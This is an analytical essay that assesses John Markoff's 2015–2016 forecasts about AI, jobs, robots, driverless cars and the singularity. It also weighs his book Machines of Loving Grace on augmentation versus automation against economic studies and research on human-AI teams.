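US evidence largely supports his retreat from the "jobpocalypse". He counted 140 million Americans at work in 2015, and by 2025 there were nearly 160 million on payrolls. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption of the labor market since the release of ChatGPT. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in "Canaries in the Coal Mine?" (2025), found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Customer service was one of the affected fields.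 Markoff had told Bishop that phone sales and technical support would be among the first jobs that machines would "sweep into", and that forecast held up.

He also predicted that deploying the technology would "take more time than people think". That looks right so far. Fortune reported in December 2026 that a quarter of US businesses used AI, four years after ChatGPT appeared.

### Robots' bodies and machines' minds

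By 2015, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all warned that AI might endanger humanity. Markoff replied in May with *Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away* (2015), a preview of a Pentagon contest for rescue robots. He forecast that the robots would fail at many of the eight tasks and wrote that nobody needed to worry about a Terminator "anytime soon".

Both of his own forecasts held up. Only three robots completed the tasks, and the winner took about 45 minutes to do work that a person could do in less than ten. Robots' bodies have improved since then, but they remain far behind people's. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home. When The Wall Street Journal tried it, a person was controlling it remotely, and it took about five minutes to put three items into a dishwasher.

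Markoff answered Musk, Hawking and Gates's worries about machine intelligence with evidence from a robot contest about walking and opening doors. The print headline, "A Reality Check for A.I.", also presented the contest as a test of AI. But Markoff wrote in the same article that researchers had noticed for decades that the simplest tasks for people, such as taking a coin out of a pocket, are the hardest for machines. If so, a clumsy robot is poor evidence about how soon a computer might do difficult mathematics.

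His one source on thinking was Gill Pratt, who ran the contest. Pratt told him that machines had made extraordinary progress in perception but little in "cognition", meaning planning and other higher-level processes. This was a fair description of the technology in 2015. The other experts in the article were also roboticists, and none of them gave a date for machines that think.

### "The Next Wave", July 2015

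Markoff made the full case in *The Next Wave* (2015), a conversation published by the website Edge. He said of the claim that AI was an existential threat, "I simply don't see it." He thought the claim depended on the exponential acceleration of computing, which had stopped, because the price of a transistor had not fallen for two years. Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would overtake people by 2045, argued that another technology would take over when silicon reached its limits. "Maybe he's right," Markoff said, "but right now that's not what's going on."

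His second argument was that although deep learning had dramatically improved object and speech recognition, there had been no breakthroughs "in planning and thinking". He therefore doubted that robots would wait tables or flip hamburgers as soon as people expected. He ended by forecasting that in 2045 the world would "look more like it looks today than you think". It is too early to judge that forecast.

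Two of the smaller forecasts in the conversation were about 2020. Markoff said that by then people over 65 would outnumber children under five for the first time in history. He was right, as the United Nations dates the crossover to 2018. He also repeated a prediction that traffic on Route 101, Silicon Valley's main highway, would come to "a dead stop" in 2020. That was wrong, and traffic instead fell sharply that spring because of the pandemic.

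His "best bet" for what would follow the smartphone was augmented reality, using glasses that overlay computer images on the world. He wondered whether it would take five, ten or fifteen years. The first two dates have passed without success, and the last is 2030. Microsoft stopped making the HoloLens, which had impressed him, in 2024, and he later told Fortin he was disappointed by the slow progress.

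### What Moore's law could and couldn't show

Markoff's premise about transistors was reasonable in 2015, although Intel disputed it. The conclusion he drew from it was wrong, and the numbers show why.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI (September 2026), in "AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology", estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Answering questions on a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents.

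The two figures measure different things. A transistor is an ingredient, and a benchmark score is a result. Roughly,

$$\text{cost of a score}=\text{price of one operation}\times\text{number of operations needed}$$

Cheaper transistors reduce only the first factor. If the price of an operation fell 1.4-fold a year, in step with Moore's law, the remaining improvement of 13 ÷ 1.4, or about ninefold a year, would have to come from elsewhere. Developers found better training methods and data, and trained small models to imitate large ones. Chip designers built processors for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks can tolerate, which makes operations cheaper even if transistors don't get cheaper. Competition also pushed down prices.

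Epoch AI's figure covers scores that some model has already reached. The most capable models also advanced because companies spent far more money. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Most of that growth came from using more chips for longer. A pause in the decline of transistor prices makes this expensive but doesn't prevent it, and the gains from scale described in Markoff's own cat story were a reason to expect somebody to pay.

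The logic also had a gap. Even a permanent end to Moore's law would not have ruled out I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, because the machines could make progress by improving software on the chips they already had.

### "Zero" chance of a driverless ride

In 2015 Bishop asked Markoff how likely it was that his four-year-old daughter would drive or ride in a fully autonomous car by the time she reached driving age, in 12 years. "This is controversial but my sense is zero," Markoff said. He cited unusual situations on the road, regulation and liability. He also described the "handoff problem". Google had found that employees using its cars stopped paying attention and even fell asleep, so they could not take over quickly in an emergency.

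The forecast failed more than a year before its deadline. Waymo carries paying passengers in several American cities, and in 2025 it began offering accounts in Phoenix to teenagers as young as 14. It solved the handoff problem by removing the human driver, which Markoff had thought would take too long. He had come close to the right answer earlier in the same interview, when he called slow, driverless cars in a defined urban area a possible "workable transportation solution". Driverless taxis started in defined areas, then began to drive faster and cover more ground.

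Google's own people were too optimistic. Urmson said in a 2015 TED talk that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a license in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure his son didn't need one. That date passed before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. Markoff's forecast was more accurate for the first five years, but he was wrong to predict "zero" rather than a later arrival than Google expected.

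Markoff recalled in 2023, on Emerson Collective's podcast *Technically Optimistic*, that in 2015 and 2016 he used to promise to buy dinner if a driverless car picked him up in San Francisco and took him to Palo Alto. "I haven't lost that bet yet," he said, adding that it would be "nip and tuck". In November 2025 Waymo began taking passengers on freeways and joined its San Francisco and Silicon Valley service areas, so the ride is now available.

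### The singularity, "probably not in your lifetime"

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. The following month Markoff published *When Is the Singularity?* (2016), whose full headline includes the answer "Probably Not in Your Lifetime". He begins by rejecting the idea that computers will outstrip people within many readers' lifetimes, then writes, "You won't be obsolete for a long time, if ever, most researchers say."

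Markoff named no survey and quoted no current researcher, though surveys existed. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had asked several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and the median date for a 50% chance was 2040. In a larger survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, a few months after the article, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Many of Markoff's readers could expect to be alive at both dates.

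His reporting of doubts about an "intelligence explosion" was better supported, and the 2009 panel had shared those doubts. In Grace's survey, half the researchers thought the argument for one was probably wrong. When the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled fellows of the AAAI in 2016, more than nine in ten expected superintelligence to be over 25 years away or never to arrive. So "most researchers" did doubt that it was close, but the headline wrongly suggested that they had ruled it out for a lifetime.

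Markoff again supported his skepticism with Moore's law, and also with the field's record of broken promises. In the early 1960s John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", told the Pentagon that a machine with human-level intelligence would take a decade to build. This history was a good reason to distrust confident timelines, but it did not mean that progress would stay slow. Markoff also argued that biologists did not understand intelligence well enough to provide a model for computers.

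AI's mathematical results in 2026 are the best evidence against that last argument, because the systems that produced them did not need a biological theory of intelligence. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that in October models from OpenAI and Anthropic each disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which had been a standard assumption about how much work certain logic puzzles require. In November mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI. Markoff was right, however, when he told Bishop in 2015 that programs taking school tests had trouble recognizing the arrows in diagrams.

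His forecast that there would be "no quick path to thinking machines" has therefore failed, if proving hard theorems counts as thinking and a decade counts as quick. The headline's forecast is not yet due, but people close to AI development now expect much shorter timelines. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a less demanding standard, before 2028. Both have an interest in their company's success, and neither was describing a singularity.

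Markoff was most certain about consciousness. Asked whether machines would be self-aware by 2045, he told Bishop, "Absolutely zero." That forecast can't be judged for another 19 years, and may be impossible to judge even then without an agreed test for self-awareness. He also said that machines would not design themselves "in our lifetime". It is too early to judge that forecast too, but it looks much weaker than it did, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, though people still direct the work.

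The absence of a catastrophe so far does not settle whether Markoff was right to dismiss existential risk. Of his two main reasons, the pause in Moore's law turned out not to matter much, and the lack of progress in reasoning no longer applies. He did think the warnings had done some good by drawing attention to machines with the power to make decisions, especially decisions to kill.

### Compared with other forecasters

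In "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that specialist forecasters and the public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

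Todd's forecasts show that Markoff's error was common, even among people who had seen ChatGPT. They cover a later period than Markoff's, so they can't show how he ranked among his contemporaries. Markoff had less evidence in 2015, but he also made his forecast harder to get right by saying "zero" when "unlikely" would have been enough.

ChatGPT impressed Markoff, but he remained skeptical of claims about AI's future impact. In May 2023 he told Emerson Collective that the new systems were a "phase change" and that he had never seen a technology affect so many kinds of work. Yet when asked about the impact of AI from then on, he answered, "I'm so skeptical," and compared the claims to those once made for self-driving cars. He called early AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, "dancing dogs" that "don't work yet". That was true in 2023, but by late 2026 such agents often finished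 software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In that interview he raised risks more immediate than extinction. He worried about false statements, about who would be liable for harm, and about people's readiness to treat a machine as conscious. He also said that in Silicon Valley any prediction more than two or three years ahead "might as well be" science fiction. He had given his two zeros for dates well beyond that limit, 12 and 30 years ahead.

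## Machines of Loving Grace: replacing people or augmenting them

Markoff set his reporting on robots and neural networks within a longer history in *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Ecco published in August 2015. The book follows two research traditions that began near Stanford University in the early 1960s. John McCarthy wanted to build a thinking machine, while Douglas Engelbart wanted computers to extend what people could do, which he called intelligence augmentation (IA). Markoff argues that engineers must still choose between replacing people and augmenting them, and he wants them to choose augmentation.

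Markoff's thesis depends on three claims: AI and intelligence augmentation (IA) are distinct design philosophies, designers determine the outcome by choosing between them, and augmentation is better for people.

### The engineers who changed sides

Markoff tells much of the history through people who moved from one tradition to the other. *The Transhuman Condition* (Markoff, 2015), an extract from the book published in Harper's, starts with Bill Duvall, a Berkeley dropout who joined the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). There he worked on Shakey, a six-foot stack of sensors and motorized wheels that was the first mobile robot meant to be truly autonomous. Shakey stood motionless for minutes before each move and often broke down or ran out of power.

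Down the hall, Engelbart's group was building the oN-Line System (NLS), software to help small teams organize their work and think better together. Engelbart invented the mouse as part of this project. Duvall moved to Engelbart's lab, and on October 29, 1969, he connected NLS to a computer in Los Angeles, the first link over the network that became the internet.

Tom Gruber made a similar move decades later. Boing Boing's *Artificial Intelligence, considered* describes him as a co-creator of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, who started in AI and "gravitated towards IA". In a passage quoted in Robohub's *New book by John Markoff explores common ground between humans and robots* (2015), Markoff wrote that Siri put Steve Jobs firmly on the side of "augmentation and partnership".

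The Harper's extract also repeats wording from Markoff's June 2012 story on Google's cat-recognizing network, including the claim of "roughly doubling" accuracy, which he had corrected in November 2012.

### The title and the reviews

The book's title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines people freed from work and returned to nature while machines look after them. In an interview for Whitman College's *Rise of the Robots*, Markoff said that he loved the poem's "note of irony" and that his editor had chosen the title. He told PBS News Hour's *NewsHour Bookshelf* in September 2015 that he might have put a question mark after it. Dario Amodei's 2024 essay of the same name is about the good that powerful AI could do.

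Reviewers mostly accepted the division between AI and IA. Inside Higher Ed praised Markoff for showing technology as the work of small groups making choices. It applied his distinction to online teaching, where some developers wanted to replace educators and others wanted to strengthen educators' relationship with students. The Economist also approved of his focus on personalities, "since technology depends on the values of its creators", according to excerpts on the website of the bookseller Nightbird Books.

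Others wanted more analysis. Kirkus Reviews called the book jargon-heavy and too biographical, and complained that Markoff acknowledged the likelihood of profound job losses without fully exploring it. The blog Mal Warwick on Books gave it three stars and found its conclusion ambiguous. Novash (2015) took from the book that society as a whole, not only developers, should be thinking about the consequences. Economists later raised a similar point as an objection to arguments like Markoff's.

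### One model, two uses

Markoff assigns technologies to each philosophy. In the Harper's extract, he calls Google's driverless car "a pure AI" and describes PageRank, the algorithm that ranked web pages using the links people had made between them, as perhaps the most powerful example of augmentation in history.

Whether a technology is labeled as replacing people or augmenting them depends on whose work one looks at. PageRank helped people search the web, but it also did the job of the Yahoo editors who compiled a directory by hand. Shakey's designers invented A*, a method of finding the shortest path between two points. Navigation software uses such methods to guide human drivers, and a variant of A* planned paths for Junior, the driverless car that a Stanford team entered in a Pentagon race in 2007.

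Markoff called the two traditions "both a dichotomy and a paradox", because technologies that extend people's intellectual power "can displace them as well" (quoted in Perkowitz, 2016, *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*). He went further in *Two computer scientists, two visions* (Markoff, 2024), writing that IA also "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary". He wondered whether chatbots were "some strange amalgam of the two".

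Language models strengthen that suspicion, because the same model can answer one person's questions and work unattended for another. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), a classifier rated how much decision-making people left to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code, which is built for longer independent work, scored higher than Anthropic's chat and Cowork products for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average gap was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more of the same tasks.

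Blog posts are the clearest case. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Claude Code sessions more often use the strongest models, but a gap of 0.26 points remained when Anthropic compared only sessions run on Sonnet, its mid-range model.

The distinction between AI and IA therefore still describes how somebody uses a system, but it no longer separates one kind of technology from another. Even uses can be hard to classify. Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if the user asks for an edited email and then a more casual version, although many people would call that collaboration.

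The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman offers a better scheme, which treats human control and automation as separate dimensions. Engineers often assume that more of one means less of the other. But a digital camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer still decides what to photograph and when.

Markoff profiled Shneiderman in The New York Times in May 2020, in "A Case for Cooperation Between Machines and Humans". According to the University of Maryland's *Shneiderman's human-computer interaction advocacy profiled in The New York Times*, the article presented him as an opponent of "blindly automating tasks with computers" who thought fully automated cars were misguided. Shneiderman said it presented his position well. His stated aim in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, is to "amplify, rather than erode, human agency", which is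 close to Engelbart's aim. But Shneiderman's scheme lets designers use a great deal of automation to pursue it.

### Who makes the choice

Markoff took his emphasis on designers partly from Alan Kay, a computer scientist who told him that whether machines become our slaves, masters or partners is "a design question". In the Whitman College interview, Markoff rejected the "crank-turning mentality" of engineers who see themselves as cogs. In the Harper's extract, he asked whether we will "design humans into or out of the systems" that transport us, feed us and make our goods.

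Economists have replied that engineers don't make this choice alone, or even mainly. In "The Turing Trap" (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson argued that technologists, executives and policymakers all have excessive incentives to automate. Workers can demand a share of the gains from a machine that is useful only in their hands, but the owner of a machine that replaces them no longer needs to bargain with them. An employer may therefore prefer automation even when augmentation would create more value overall.

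Taxes in the United States also favor replacing workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that effective tax rates were above 25% on labor but had fallen to about 5% on equipment and software. A machine that costs slightly more than the worker it replaces can still save the employer money after tax.

Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are closer to Markoff in *Power and Progress* (2023). They also believe that people choose the direction of technology, and they admire Engelbart's work. But they think the choice reflects who holds power, so they look to unions, regulation and tax reform more than to engineers' consciences.

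Markoff had already conceded much of this. He wrote in the Harper's extract that companies decide about technology "largely on the basis of profitability and efficiency", and that it would be remarkable for a Silicon Valley company to reject a profitable technology on ethical grounds. He told PBS News Hour that if cost is the only question in a "purely capitalist system", there is no obvious reason to keep the human.

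His hopeful example in that interview also supports the economists' argument. Momentum Machines, a San Francisco start-up, planned to automate hamburger making, keep a human "concierge" in each restaurant, and help its staff get an education so they could move on after two years. Helping with education was a decision about how to treat employees, and a restaurant could have used the same robot without offering that help.

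Recent interviews with businesses point the same way. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, some had widened jobs so that one person could run a whole process, while others moved staff to work that the models couldn't do. The interviews show that employers made different decisions with the same product, but not how common each decision was, because the researchers chose the companies for variety.

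The best answer to the economists is that employers can choose only among tools somebody has built, and a tool's details can matter a great deal. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested the effect of such details on nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students in "Generative AI Can Harm Learning" (2024). Some students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4. Others used a tutor version of the same model, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of the answer, and a control group had no AI. During practice, the ordinary version raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% below the control group, while those who had used the tutor did about as well as the control group.

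The underlying model was the same in both cases, so design made the difference. This is stronger evidence of design's influence than the gap between Claude Code and chat, where people who want to delegate may pick the product built for it. But somebody had to pay for the teachers' hints, and a school that cared only about homework scores would have had less reason to do so. Markoff's claim that designers decide the outcome is therefore too strong, although they do influence it.

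### What happened to human-computer chess teams

Chess has a long record of what happens to a partnership between person and machine as the machine improves. Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, promoted a form of chess that let players consult a computer. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computer help. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the computer could matter more than the strength of the player or the computer.

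A simple calculation shows when a human partner helps. Suppose a machine proposes an answer to every problem and a person overrides it in a share $q$ of cases. Then

$$A_{\text{team}} = A_{\text{machine}} + q\,(h-m)$$

where $A$ is the share of correct answers, $h$ is how often the person is right in the overridden cases, and $m$ is how often the machine would have been right in those same cases. Take a machine that is right 90% of the time and a person who overrides it in one case out of ten and is right in 70% of those. If the person picks cases in which the machine is right only half the time, the team reaches 92%. If the person picks cases at random, the team falls to 88%.

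A person working with a machine doesn't need to be better than it overall, but must know when it is likely to be wrong. As the machine improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder to spot. The best chess programs now have ratings around 700 points above the best human player. The two rating scales are only roughly comparable, but a gap that size implies an expected score of under 2% for the human against the program.

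In 2017 a program called Zor won a tournament open to human-computer teams, and the best team came third. One tournament is weak evidence, and people may still help by choosing openings or directing the analysis. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, top games now nearly always end in draws, which makes it hard to show that a human adds anything.

Kasparov now calls himself the first knowledge worker of the AI era to lose his job to a machine, in Kasparov (2026), in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I’m Still Rooting for AI*. (He went on playing professionally until 2005, since people still preferred to watch people.)

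The Cornell computer scientist Jon Kleinberg draws a different lesson from chess. In KQED's *The Problem with Having a Superhuman Teammate (with Jon Kleinberg)* (2026), a November podcast episode, he discusses how even a brilliant AI partner can make decisions that people don't understand or leave them with tasks they can't finish.

Kleinberg had studied the problem with Karim Hamade and colleagues in "Designing Skill-Compatible AI" (2024). In one of their games, a strong and a weak chess program played on the same side, and a coin toss decided which of them made each move. A conventional top program was a poor partner because it played as though equally good moves would follow. The researchers built programs that allowed for the partner's mistakes. These were weaker at ordinary chess but did better in the shared game. The weak partners were also programs, some of them trained to imitate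 human players, so the result may not fully apply to people. It suggests that designers can make a superhuman machine a better teammate, provided that the human still has a role.

### Human-AI teams outside chess

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in "When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful" (2024). Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two working together. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

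The average combines opposite results, which fit the chess example. When people alone were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's by 0.54. On decision-making tasks, teams did worse than the better of the two alone. They seemed to do better when creating something, such as text or images, but only about a tenth of the comparisons covered such tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero. The experiments came out between January 2020 and June 2023, so most tested AI much weaker than today's.

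In two later medical trials, physicians using GPT-4 did not clearly outperform the model alone, and access to it clearly raised their scores in only one. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult cases to diagnose. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In the second trial, on treatment decisions, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by about 6.5 points, roughly to the level of the model alone.

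None of this refutes Markoff, because people care about more than accuracy. A patient may want a doctor who can explain a decision and answer for it. But "better for people" needs a definition, and replacing people is sometimes better by an obvious one. Perkowitz, reviewing the book, suggested that it might be better to keep people driving, with help from sensors and software. Waymo's serious-injury record and the trouble Google's employees had staying alert now weigh against that suggestion.

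Markoff softened his position on care for the elderly. According to Perkowitz, he called the prospect of robot caregivers "disturbing" in the book and preferred using technology to help human carers. In September 2015 he told PBS News Hour that maybe "elder care robots will come in time to take care of us".

### Who gains from augmentation

Most people who use AI still do some of the work themselves. In September 2025 Anthropic classed about half of the use of Claude.ai, its consumer service, as automated, compared with 77% of business use through its API, which lets other software call the model. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that by November 2025 the automated share on Claude.ai had slipped to 45%, with 52% augmented. In data from February 2026, Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation had risen slightly further on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in the API, though API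 use was still far more likely to involve handing over a whole task. Anthropic's June report gives no overall split.

The February data support Markoff in one respect. People who had used Claude for at least six months worked back and forth with it more and delegated less than newer users. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 4 percentage points after Anthropic adjusted for differences in tasks and other factors. But Claude judged which conversations succeeded, and people who had done badly with it may have stopped using it.

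In its June survey, by contrast, Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to their activity and found that those who automated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. Users who delegated more also reported learning at the same rate as everyone else. But the respondents were far more likely than the general population to work in computing or management, and people enthusiastic about AI may both delegate more to it and expect more from it. The respondents had also chosen to automate their own tasks, which is quite different from having an employer do it.

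In the same Anthropic survey, 86% of users reported that AI had improved the speed of their work, 82% its scope and 69% its quality, while 57% felt that it had made their skills more valuable. These are users' judgments of their own work, so they can't show whether it improved.

Workers who save time with AI don't necessarily get to keep it. The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that, among the uses with a clear benefit in Anthropic's company interviews, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave anyone more rest. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

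Those figures support the economists more than Markoff. An assistant can augment a worker in the way Engelbart intended while the employer keeps nearly all of the gain. Still, augmentation looks better for jobs so far. In the payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the fall in young workers' employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks.

### "Verify, but never trust"

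In his 2024 essay, Markoff moved from what designers should build to how people should behave. He still wanted a "bright line" between human and machine. The book had asked designers to draw that line, according to CASBS's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a summary from the Stanford center where he had been a visiting scholar. In the essay, he also wanted removable interfaces, so that people kept control over when to use AI. Above all, he wanted a generation taught to "verify, but never trust" and to think critically about machines that have no moral compass.

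AI agents produce work faster than people can read and verify it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees built tools to monitor the agents instead.

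Anthropic is an extreme case, since it makes the agents and has organized its work around them. But its employees already have to decide which output to check, and the chess calculation shows how much depends on choosing well. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person. An employer who wants faster work therefore has a reason to let agents continue without waiting.
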